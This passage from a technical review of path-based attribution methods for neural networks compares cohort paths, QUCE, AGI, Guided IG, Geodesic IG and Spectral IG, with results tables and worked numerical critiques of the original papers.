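A synthetic dataset avoids the circularity because the causal variants are known without altering the model's input. Niwarthana and colleagues simulated people's genotypes from real human genetic sequences, chose 30 variants to cause the disease, and trained the same type of network on the simulated data. They then used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each method ranked the 30 variants above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

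They also included a variant of IG that keeps the straight line but moves the baseline closer to the data. The first three results columns cover effects that involve interactions, and the last covers purely additive effects.

| Method | 200 people | 500 people | 2,000 people | 2,000 people, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Discretized IG | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
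| IG with a baseline closer to the data | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Cohort path | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

This is the best evidence for the method. With 2,000 people and interacting variants, it scores 0.57, compared with 0.31 for IG. With additive effects there is no real gain, which is expected if the network learned an additive function, because the attributions then don't depend on the path.

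The table also shows that stopping only at genotype combinations people carry explains just part of the improvement. Discretized IG achieves half of it while still visiting combinations that nobody carries. Moving the baseline closer to the data achieves slightly more than half with a straight path.

With 200 people, the cohort path scores only 0.19 and IG 0.11, and the real study had even fewer people in its training set. The attribution methods may not be the only cause of the low scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that reached 100 percent accuracy on a synthetic dataset while ignoring some of the features planted in it, and a network trained on 200 people may well have missed many of the 30 variants. Either way, a high rank in the Parkinson's study is weak evidence that a particular variant matters, as Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge. Six of the cohort path's top 100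 variants already had known links to the disease, compared with three for IG and an expected 1.7 by chance. Niwarthana and colleagues do not count this as validation, partly because the model learned from the same population in which researchers had found those links.

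## QUCE: learning a path with low reconstruction loss

The cohort path needs a dataset dense enough for a chain of similar people to link the baseline to the input. QUCE (Quantified Uncertainty Counterfactual Explanations) uses a model of the data instead. An optimiser moves the input step by step towards a different prediction, while an autoencoder's loss penalises points far from the data. These steps form the interpolation path. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024) tested QUCE on seven tabular datasets, most of them medical.

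### Counterfactual examples as endpoints

A counterfactual example is an altered version of an input that the model classifies differently. If a model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual might be the same applicant with monthly expenses 10 percent lower. The basic way to find one is gradient descent on a loss with two terms, one that penalizes missing the desired prediction and one that penalizes distance from the original input.

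Very different counterfactuals can satisfy such a loss. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to alter an image of a 9, and a digit classifier read each result as a 7 with high confidence. The basic method's image was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second method's image looked like an adversarial example, an input with small changes that fool the model. The third method searched an autoencoder's compressed representation, and its image looked much more like a real 7.

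A counterfactual can also serve as one end of an interpolation path. The attributions then divide up the difference between the predictions for the input and the counterfactual, which is easier to interpret than a difference from a black image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that maps that simply show how the input and the counterfactual differ also highlight slight intensity changes and artefacts with almost no effect on the decision. A path attribution multiplies each change by the gradient, so such changes receive almost no attribution.

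### Adversarial Gradient Integration

The main competitor in the QUCE experiments is Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) introduced in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* to avoid having to choose a baseline. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients of all the classes sum to zero, and the gradient for the true class is minus the sum of the others. Pan and colleagues therefore treat "why is this a koala?" as a collection of questions about why it is not each of the other classes. For one false class, AGI works as follows:

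1. Compute the gradients of the false class's probability and the true class's probability at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the false class's probability.
3. Multiply each pixel's movement by its gradient for the true class, and subtract the product from that pixel's attribution. The minus sign is there because the path formally runs back from the adversarial example to the input.
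4. Repeat until the model predicts the false class or the steps run out.

On ImageNet, Pan and colleagues summed the results over 20 randomly chosen false classes. The attributions depend on which classes are chosen. When the false class was toilet tissue, AGI highlighted only the koala, but when it was a polecat, AGI also highlighted part of the tree trunk, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats do not. AGI therefore replaces the choice of baseline with a choice of classes, and summing over a sample makes that choice less visible.

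On InceptionV3, AGI had an insertion score of 0.561, compared with 0.294 for IG, but its deletion score was worse, at 0.048 compared with 0.032. ResNet152 showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues discount the deletion scores because adversarial effects make very small values less informative. They also tried straight lines from the same adversarial examples and found that the resulting maps were sparser, though they show this only in example images.

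Nothing in AGI keeps the points on the path close to the data. QUCE adds a penalty for this purpose.

### What the autoencoder loss measures

An ordinary autoencoder compresses each input x into a single short code z before rebuilding it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead produces a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x). Training keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. The loss for an input is:

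VAEL(x) = E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z)] − E_q[log p(x|z)]

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for x is from the fixed distribution. The second part is the reconstruction loss, which is high if the decoder assigns x a low probability given its code.

The loss is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), although Duell and colleagues call it the ELBO. The ELBO is never higher than log p(x), the log of the probability density that the VAE assigns to x, so VAEL(x) is never lower than −log p(x). A low loss therefore guarantees that the VAE assigns x a fairly high density. A high loss does not guarantee a low density, because the bound may be loose.

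The divergence catches some unusual inputs that reconstruction alone would miss. In the earlier loan example, everyone pays 40 percent of income in tax. An autoencoder with a one-number code could learn this rule and perfectly reconstruct an applicant with a thousand times anyone's real income, as long as the taxes matched. With a standard normal p(z) and a code distribution of standard deviation 1, the divergence adds 4.5 to the loss for a code centred 3 units from zero and 50 for one centred 10 units away.

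### How the optimiser creates the path

QUCE searches for a counterfactual xᶜ that minimises

λ₁ · (−log F(τ|xᶜ)) + λ₂ · ½‖xᶜ − x‖² + λ₃ · VAEL(xᶜ)

where F(τ|xᶜ) is the model's probability for the target class τ. The first term rewards a high probability for that class, the second penalises distance from the input x, and the third penalises points that the VAE considers unlikely. The user sets the three weights. Duell and colleagues describe lowering λ₃ as tolerating more uncertainty, which they consider acceptable for some purposes.

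The search starts at the input itself. With a learning rate φ, each step of plain gradient descent is:

xᶜ ← xᶜ − φ · [−λ₁∇F/F + λ₂(xᶜ − x) + λ₃∇VAEL(xᶜ)]

QUCE stores the point reached after each step. If the final point has a high enough probability for the target class, it becomes the counterfactual, and straight segments between the stored points form the path.

The distance term has no effect on the first step because xᶜ − x is still zero. A feature can therefore move away early and come back once the distance term has grown.

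The autoencoder term applies only to the current point. QUCE doesn't add up the loss over the path or compare alternative routes to the same endpoint, so it doesn't directly minimise path uncertainty, the average autoencoder loss over the path's points. The optimiser can pass through unlikely points as long as the total loss keeps falling. For example, raising the target probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers −log F by 1.61. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both 1 and the distance term is negligible, the VAE loss could rise by almost that much. Such a rise would be larger than QUCE's average path uncertainty on any of the seven datasets.

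The choice of optimiser also affects the attributions. In the model F = 0.2 + 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂, with only the probability term active, plain gradient descent moves x₂ three times as far as x₁ because the gradient for x₂ is three times as large. The attribution multiplies this distance by the gradient again, so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1 to 9, as they would be under IDGI. Duell and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each feature's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves both features equally far, so the ratio is 1 to 3. Each result is correct for the change that its optimiser made, but it depends on the optimiser as well as the model.

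### From the path to the attributions

The appendix to the 2024 paper gives the formula that the implementation uses. With x⁽ⁱ⁾ as the point after i steps, the attribution for feature j is:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ − xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + α(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)) dα

This is IG summed over the segments, with each integral approximated by a right-hand Riemann sum. The path runs from the input to the counterfactual, so a positive attribution means the feature's change raised the probability of the target class. Reversing the path makes the counterfactual the baseline and flips every sign.

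For example, take F = x₁·x₂ and a path from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.2) to (1, 1). The first segment adds 0.05 to each feature's attribution. The second adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for x₁ and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for x₂. The totals are 0.35 and 0.65, which sum to the change in output of 1. A straight line would give each feature 0.5.

The more compact formula in the main text multiplies a path integral by the total displacement xᶜ − x. The integral already includes the distance moved, so this counts it twice. With this formula, recording a patient's height in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its attribution by 100. In the example, the formula multiplies the total change of 1 by each feature's displacement of 1, so the attributions sum to 2. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2025) removed the extra factor in the version of *QUCE* published by the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining.

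One argument still relies on the old formula. Both versions state that a feature with the same value in the input and the counterfactual gets no attribution, because QUCE multiplies its gradient by zero. As on the cohort path, this is false if the feature's value changes along the path and then returns, and QUCE has no equivalent of the betweenness constraint to prevent that. For F = x₁·x₂ on a path from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0), x₂ starts and ends at 0 but gets an attribution of −1.

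### What the error bars mean

Rerunning a path method reveals nothing about its uncertainty, so Duell and colleagues base their error bars on how well the VAE reconstructs the counterfactual:

1. Pass the counterfactual xᶜ through the VAE to get a reconstruction x̂ᶜ.
2. Take the absolute difference between xᶜ and x̂ᶜ for each feature. This vector is ε.
3. Compute attributions from xᶜ to xᶜ + ε, and again from xᶜ to xᶜ − ε.
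4. Report the two results as the uncertainty of each feature's attribution.

Suppose a model has one feature and outputs F = x² between 0 and 1. The input is 0.2 and the counterfactual is 0.8, so the attribution is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. If the VAE reconstructs 0.8 as 0.75, the error is 0.05. Moving the counterfactual up to 0.85 adds 0.0825 to the output, and moving it down to 0.75 subtracts 0.0775. The uncertainty bar around 0.60 therefore runs from 0.5225 to 0.6825.

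The bar reflects uncertainty about the endpoint. It would be the same if the output zigzagged between 0.2 and 0.7, as long as the output still equalled x² at 0.2 and from 0.7 upwards. With one feature, the zigzag would not affect the attribution either, because of completeness. With several features, erratic gradients can change how the total divides among them, and the bars would not show this change.

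A confident classifier also produces short bars. With a logistic output, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small reconstruction error produces a bar about 25 times shorter. The first term of QUCE's loss pushes the probability towards 1, so it can shorten the bars without making the counterfactual more realistic.

When there are several features, QUCE moves them all up together and then all down together, but the reconstruction is usually higher in some features and lower in others. Suppose the counterfactual applicant has an income of 1 and taxes of 0.5, and the VAE changes these to 1.1 and 0.44, which satisfies the 40 percent rule. QUCE then computes the bars from (1.1, 0.56) and (0.9, 0.44), neither of which satisfies the rule. QUCE also doesn't state a probability that the bars contain a correct value, so they are not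 confidence intervals.

The conference version also bounds the numerical error on a segment by the difference between the right-hand and left-hand Riemann sums. For the earlier x² example with ten points, the bound is 0.2 and the actual error is 0.1. The proof assumes that the gradient only rises or only falls along the path, so it excludes the most worrying case, a gradient that fluctuates. If the gradient rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as sin(πα), the two sums are equal and the bound is zero, but with ten points both sums give 0.631 instead of the exact 0.637. The assumption is more plausible on the short segments between optimiser steps than on the whole path.

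### Averaging over many counterfactuals

Several counterfactuals may be equally good, and a random optimiser may find a different one on each run. QUCE therefore has a variant, exQUCE, that generates k counterfactuals and averages their attributions. This resembles expected gradients, except that the endpoints are generated counterfactuals instead of examples from the data.

Duell and colleagues give two reasons for averaging. First, nobody may know which route leads to a different outcome, for example when several treatments could help a patient. Second, reversing the paths turns the counterfactuals into a set of baselines, so the explanation no longer relies on a single one. Completeness holds on average, meaning that the mean attributions sum to the mean output at the counterfactuals minus the output at the input.

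Averaging attributions across counterfactuals can hide disagreement between them. Suppose an applicant could get a loan by either raising their income or reducing their debt. One counterfactual attributes 0.5 to income and 0 to debt, and the other attributes 0 to income and 0.5 to debt. exQUCE gives each feature 0.25, which describes neither option. Averaging the error bars doesn't reveal the disagreement, because each bar measures uncertainty about one endpoint, not the difference between the two explanations. The variance of the attributions across counterfactuals would show the disagreement, but QUCE does not report it. The comparative experiments used only the single-path version, so they don't test whether averaging helps.

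### Path uncertainty on seven datasets

Five of the datasets come from the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset modelled on English cancer records, and their task is to predict whether a patient survives for at least six months. The sixth concerns COVID infection rates in UK regions, and the task for the seventh is to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign. For each dataset, Duell and colleagues explained 100 training and 100 test instances, with 1,000 steps per path.

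The experiment compares QUCE with AGI and with IG along a straight line from the input to QUCE's counterfactual. Because this line has the same endpoints as QUCE's path, comparing the two tests whether the path's shape matters. The table gives average path uncertainty (lower is better).

| Dataset | QUCE, training | Straight line, training | AGI, training | QUCE, test | Straight line, test | AGI, test |
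|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.83 |
| Skin cancer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| Lymphoma | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Rectal cancer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.19 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| COVID | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.01 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Breast tumours | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

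QUCE beats AGI in every comparison, often by a wide margin, but its results hardly differ from those of the straight line. On the lung training data, the figures are 0.92 ± 0.32 for QUCE, 0.95 ± 0.32 for the straight line and 1.94 ± 1.86 for AGI. The straight line therefore achieves 97 percent of QUCE's improvement over AGI on this data, and at least 70 percent in each of the 14 comparisons.

Most of the gain thus seems to come from the endpoint, although the comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect because the line also differs from AGI's path in shape. On the lung training data, the counterfactuals at the ends of AGI's paths had an average VAE loss of 2.93, compared with 1.01 for QUCE's. Duell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences from the straight line are minor and that a curved path may not always be necessary.

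The curved path still had the lower average in 10 of the 14 comparisons, tied in three and had the higher average in one. Both paths start and end at the same points, so even a difference of 0.02 could be consistent across instances, and a paired test would show whether it was. The difference was clearest on the COVID test data, at 0.61 ± 0.07 against 0.67 ± 0.05.

Differences this small could also come from how the points are spaced. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.9 along a path. Evenly spaced points average 1.0, but if three quarters of them lie in the second half, the average is 0.975, although the path is the same. Duell and colleagues expect Adam's points to become denser near the solution, so the spacing could affect the results if they averaged over the optimiser's steps. On the lung data, this would instead raise QUCE's average loss, because the counterfactuals have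 a higher loss than the average point on the path.

Duell and colleagues also expect the denser points to make the averaged gradients more reliable. But the spacing of points along a path does not change the exact attributions, so the denser points only reduce the numerical error near the end of the path.

### Do the attributions improve?

The deletion test compared QUCE with AGI and with DiCE, which generates diverse counterfactuals and derives feature attributions from them without a path. Lower scores are better.

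| Dataset | QUCE | DiCE | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.556 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Breast cancer | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| Skin cancer | 0.656 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| Lymphoma | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.607 |
| Rectal cancer | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.670 |
| COVID | 0.699 | 0.710 | 0.728 |
| Breast tumours | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.648 |

QUCE has the best score on three datasets and ties with DiCE on a fourth. AGI wins on two and DiCE on one. The average scores are 0.645 for QUCE, 0.648 for DiCE and 0.651 for AGI. Duell and colleagues are right that QUCE does better on average, but they give no margins of error, and most of the differences are tiny. On the lung data, QUCE has half the path uncertainty of AGI, but its deletion score is only 0.003 better.

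The table also leaves out the straight line to QUCE's counterfactual, a comparison that would have directly tested whether the curved path improves the attributions. The reported scores cannot show this because each method explains a change to a different endpoint.

### The autoencoder as objective and judge

Duell and colleagues make a reasonable case for QUCE's design. Gradients far from the data can be irregular, so a path should avoid such regions, and a VAE gives a general way to recognise them without a graph of real examples. QUCE also produces a counterfactual, attributions that satisfy completeness and a measure of uncertainty in one procedure, whereas DiCE and AGI do not account for whether their counterfactuals fit the data. The results support at least one part of this case, since QUCE's counterfactuals had lower VAE loss and reconstruction error than those of DiCE and AGI on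 every dataset, in both training and test data.

But QUCE, unlike the other methods, searches for points with a low VAE loss. The evaluation also uses a pre-trained VAE, and Duell and colleagues don't mention a second one. If it is the same network, the results show that the optimiser lowered the loss it was given, not that the points are more realistic by an independent standard. An optimiser can lower the loss by exploiting flaws in the autoencoder, just as an adversarial example exploits flaws in a classifier. A separately trained VAE or the distance to the nearest real patient would be a better check.

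DiCE's reconstruction errors also look odd because they are identical for training and test data on four of the seven datasets, including COVID, where QUCE's error falls from 1.16 to 0.57. This may be a transcription error, but it does not affect the path comparison, which leaves out DiCE.

Altmeyer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to counterfactuals that rely on a separate model of the data. Such a model can make a counterfactual plausible without making it faithful, meaning consistent with what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. To measure faithfulness, they use the classifier's scores to generate typical members of the class, then compute the counterfactual's distance from them. Their method, ECCCo, uses those scores to search for counterfactuals and needs no autoencoder.

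The objection applies only partly to QUCE, whose attributions always come from the classifier's gradients. The VAE affects where QUCE evaluates those gradients. However, the VAE's loss does not depend on the class, so a point can have a low loss because it resembles a typical member of the original class. If the classifier mislabels that point as the target class, the point can satisfy all three terms of QUCE's loss without resembling anything in the target class.

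The conference version concludes that QUCE provides "more reliable gradients on the majority of datasets", but neither version measures gradient norms or changes in the gradient along the path, which Niwarthana and colleagues measured for genotypes. The claim depends on the assumption that a lower autoencoder loss makes gradients more reliable. In the loan example, the altered model had extreme gradients even for realistic applicants, so a low loss does not guarantee reliable gradients.

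Duell and colleagues also acknowledge that users have to set the weights by hand and that QUCE treats all features as continuous, so it can pass through values between two categories that no patient could have. They do not report a comparison with λ₃ = 0, which would show how much the autoencoder term contributes beyond the probability and distance terms.

### Later work on reconstruction error

No independent tests of QUCE seem to exist. The closest later work is *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with QUCE but does not cite it. It introduces egRUE, which uses the same feature-by-feature reconstruction error to explain why a prediction is uncertain, rather than to estimate the uncertainty of an attribution.

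egRUE attaches a decoder to the classifier's own internal representation instead of training a separate VAE. It multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, and adds up the results. A poorly reconstructed feature therefore counts for little if the prediction barely depends on it. QUCE's bars have a similar property, since they multiply the reconstruction error by the gradient near the counterfactual.

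The weighting raised the correlation between estimated uncertainty and the classifier's loss from 0.589 to 0.688 on lung cancer data, and from 0.395 to 0.439 on retinal scans. egRUE also scored 0.977 at separating familiar retinal scans from scans of conditions absent from the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best competing method scored 0.734. These results suggest that reconstruction error can be a useful sign of off-data inputs. But the unfamiliar images came from other datasets, and detecting them may be much easier than detecting a slightly implausible point between two patients.

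Wang and colleagues also prove that egRUE bounds the prediction error from above and below, but only for networks whose layers are all linear and invertible. A decoder could undo such an encoder exactly, so the reconstruction error would be zero for every input and the bound would imply that the classifier is never wrong. In a user study with five medical experts, the explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in incorrect ones that egRUE had marked as uncertain. When egRUE had wrongly marked an incorrect prediction as certain, the effect was mixed, with increased confidence in four responses.

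## Paths designed to avoid unstable gradients

QUCE uses an autoencoder to help determine its path. Guided IG and Geodesic IG use the explained model's gradients and are designed to avoid regions where the model's output changes sharply. Spectral IG has the same aim but does not use the gradients to construct its path.

### The objective behind Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted a path that collects as little as possible of the credit that cancels in the total but not in the individual attributions. Their ideal path minimises the total absolute attribution that builds up along the way:

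N(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α)| dα

By completeness, this sum would equal F(x) − F(x′) for every path without the absolute values. Because it uses them, N is at least as large as the change in output, and any excess comes from positive and negative credit that would otherwise cancel.

In the earlier example, the term 0.05·sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) gives two pixels gradients of +5 and −5 over 70 percent of the straight line. This stretch contributes 3.5 and −3.5 to their attributions, so it adds 7 to N. A better path first brightens the first pixel by 0.0157, which brings the sine to its peak. Both gradients are zero there, so the two pixels can then change by equal amounts without adding to their attributions. At the end, the second pixel brightens by the remaining 0.0157. N falls from 7 to 0.1, and the attributions shrink to 0.05 and −0.05.

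That detour is easy to find because the formula is known. For a real network, finding one would require computing the gradient at every point of the input space, which is infeasible for images.

### Smallest gradients first

Guided IG replaces the ideal objective with a greedy rule:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting at the baseline.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
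3. Move only those features towards their final values, until the step has covered its equal share of the total distance (the sum of all features' changes). If they arrive too early, select the next group.
4. Add gradient times movement to the attribution of each feature that moved, and repeat.

For example, let F = x₁x₂ + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The total distance is 2, so each of four steps covers 0.5, and only one feature changes at a time.

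| Step | Current point | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ | Move | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | x₁ to 0.5 | 0 to x₁ |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | x₁ to 1 | 0 to x₁ |
| 3 | (1, 0) | finished | 2 | x₂ to 0.5 | 1 to x₂ |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | finished | 2 | x₂ to 1 | 1 to x₂ |

Guided IG gives attributions of 0 and 2, while IG gives 0.5 and 1.5. No gradient on either path is negative, so N is 2 for both. The two paths therefore score equally under the ideal objective, and the difference in attributions comes entirely from the greedy rule.

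The path can go far from the straight line, and with n features it can be up to √n times as long. Kapishnikov and colleagues worry that it may cross regions very unlike the data, so they make it pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line, and run Guided IG separately on each segment. In the example, one anchor at (0.5, 0.5) changes the attributions to 0.25 and 1.75. With 20 anchors, which they suggest as a reasonable default, the attributions are 0.48 and 1.52, almost the same as under IG.

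Each step of Guided IG depends on the previous one, so the gradients for a single image can't be computed in parallel. Pixels also move in larger jumps. With 200 steps and a tenth of the pixels moving at a time, a pixel covers roughly 5 percent of its distance per move, compared with 0.5 percent under IG. These larger jumps may be one reason for the large completeness gaps that Swain and Singhi measured for Guided IG.

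### How Guided IG did in tests

The main test in 2021 measured how well the attributions separated an object's pixels, as marked by human annotators, from the background. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Images and network | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
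| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retinal photographs, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors did much worse than IG and slightly worse than an edge detector that ignores the model (0.643). The edge detector also scored 0.61 on ImageNet, so agreement with annotators is weak evidence about what a network uses.

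Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also revealed the highest-ranked regions of each image and tracked the model's probability. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694 on this test, Guided IG without anchors 0.634 and Guided IG with 40 anchors 0.734. Guided IG without anchors scored lowest even though it had agreed best with the annotators on the same dataset.

Guided IG has done less well in later comparisons. Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, ran a similar test on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided IG beat IG on ResNet50 (0.58 against 0.53) but scored 0.02 or 0.03 lower on InceptionV3, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer.

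### Geodesic IG and its metric

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, use a geodesic as the path, which is the shortest path under a chosen metric. Their metric measures the length of a small step δ by how much it changes the output, which is approximately |∇F · δ|. The metric is JᵀJ, where J is the model's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives. For a single output, J is the gradient. Paths through steep regions are long under this metric, so the geodesic is meant to go around them.

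The exact metric does not quite work this way, because it counts only changes in output along the path. If the output never falls between x′ and x, the path's length is F(x) − F(x′), however steep the surroundings are, and all such paths tie for shortest. On the stretch with gradients of +5 and −5, the straight line has a length of zero, so no other path can be shorter. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but the problem is wider, because a step at right angles to the gradient adds no length in any region.

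The paper also proposes a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. This would rule out large positive and negative attributions that cancel. The paper's main theorem is that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic.

The linear model F = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). Its gradients are constant, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is still a shortest path, with a length of 1. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but a path from (0, 0) in that direction passes through (1, −1) and never reaches (2, 1). The axiom is also questionable, because −1 is the correct attribution for a feature that lowers the output.

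### Approximating the geodesic

In practice, Geodesic IG uses one of two approximations. Both penalise the full gradient norm, so unlike the exact metric, they discourage paths from crossing steep regions in any direction.

For data with few features, Salek and Enguehard build a graph. They sample points, connect each to its nearest neighbours, and give each connection a weight equal to its length times the average gradient norm along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route from baseline to input. Jha and colleagues had used a similar graph for RNA splicing, but without weights from the model. (The printed attribution formula multiplies each segment's average gradient by the feature's whole displacement. Cutting a straight line into ten equal segments would then make every attribution ten times as large. The general definition elsewhere in the paper is correct.)

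Such a graph is impractical for images, because no feasible sample would cover a space with so many dimensions. The second approximation starts with points on the straight line and shifts them to lower an energy, defined as the distance from the line plus β times the gradient norm. The printed formula has a minus sign before β, which would pull the path toward steep regions, but the text makes clear that the term should push it away from them. An optimiser learns an average shift and a spread for each point. The endpoints can drift too, so Salek and Enguehard add a penalty to hold them in place. If they still drift, the attributions explain a slightly different change in output.

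The graph version scored highest on half-moons, a synthetic dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes. The test ranks the data points by total absolute attribution and checks how many in the top half belong to the class being explained. Summed over noise levels, the score was 0.531 for the graph, 0.504 for the energy method, 0.487 for IG, 0.361 for Guided IG and 0.299 for random ranking. But ranking the points by just the model's output would also score very well. The test can detect cancellation, but not whether the credit is divided correctly between the two features.

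The image test used the energy method and 100 photographs from Pascal VOC. Salek and Enguehard removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured an average fall in probability, summarised over several removal levels, of 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG. Removing random pixels gave a fall of 0.16, so Geodesic IG's advantage over random removal was about twice IG's. But the figures have no margins of error, and Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for IG.

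*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) provides independent support for Geodesic IG in a comparison on ImageNet. Geodesic IG had a better deletion score than IG on both ResNet-18 (0.135 against 0.178) and Inception-v3 (0.216 against 0.271).

### Spectral IG

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, from May 2026, constructs the path from the image alone. It treats each colour channel of the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix into a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row, with a size called its singular value. The largest patterns usually contain broad shapes, while the smallest contain fine texture and noise. Adding the patterns from largest to smallest gives, at every stage, the best possible approximation of the difference for the number of patterns used.

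Neighbouring patterns overlap because adding them one at a time would make the path jumpy. With the default overlap of 0.4, the largest pattern fades in between α = 0 and α = 0.4, a pattern half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest between 0.6 and 1. An overlap of 1 gives the straight-line path of IG. The method needs one decomposition per image and takes about 16 percent longer than IG.

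As with QUCE, a pixel can get an attribution even if it has the same value in the baseline and the input. Suppose a 2 × 2 image has three white pixels (1) and one black pixel (0), and the baseline is black. The largest pattern brightens the black pixel to about 0.41 before the second pattern darkens it again. Salek and Enguehard regard such attributions as a benefit of Geodesic IG, because IG with a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a jet. But the attribution depends on how the pixel's value changes along the path, and a different path could give a different amount.

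The paper compares the methods by insertion score minus deletion score, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Network | IG | Guided IG | BlurIG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.378 |
| Pets | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
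| Pets | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pets | InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

Spectral IG beats IG and Guided IG in all nine rows, though its lead over IG is tiny on flowers with VGG16. It also beats both in a removal test designed to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer, and in tests of whether the highest attribution falls on the object.

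Much of Spectral IG's advantage over IG depends on the black baseline. On ImageNet with ResNet18, switching from black to a blurred copy of the input closed most of the gap, raising IG from 0.156 to 0.304 and lowering Spectral IG from 0.345 to 0.314. With an average-colour baseline, Guided IG scored slightly higher than Spectral IG (0.332 against 0.325). Spectral IG varied least across the three baselines, which is useful when it is unclear which one to choose.

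The coarse-to-fine order does not fully explain the gain either. Replacing the singular patterns with cosine waves, also ordered from coarse to fine, lowered the average over the nine rows from 0.405 to 0.273, below IG's 0.288. The overlap also affects the score, which on ImageNet with ResNet18 falls from 0.342 at an overlap of 0.5 to 0.230 at 0.6. The drop may be so abrupt because, up to 0.5, the finest details do not appear until the largest pattern is complete.

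On text, where the matrix holds word embeddings, the default setting did worse than IG in three of four tests. The paper attributes this to embeddings having no meaningful coarse-to-fine order. It does not measure gradient variation, so the image results are evidence of better rankings, not steadier gradients.

### Replacing the chosen baseline

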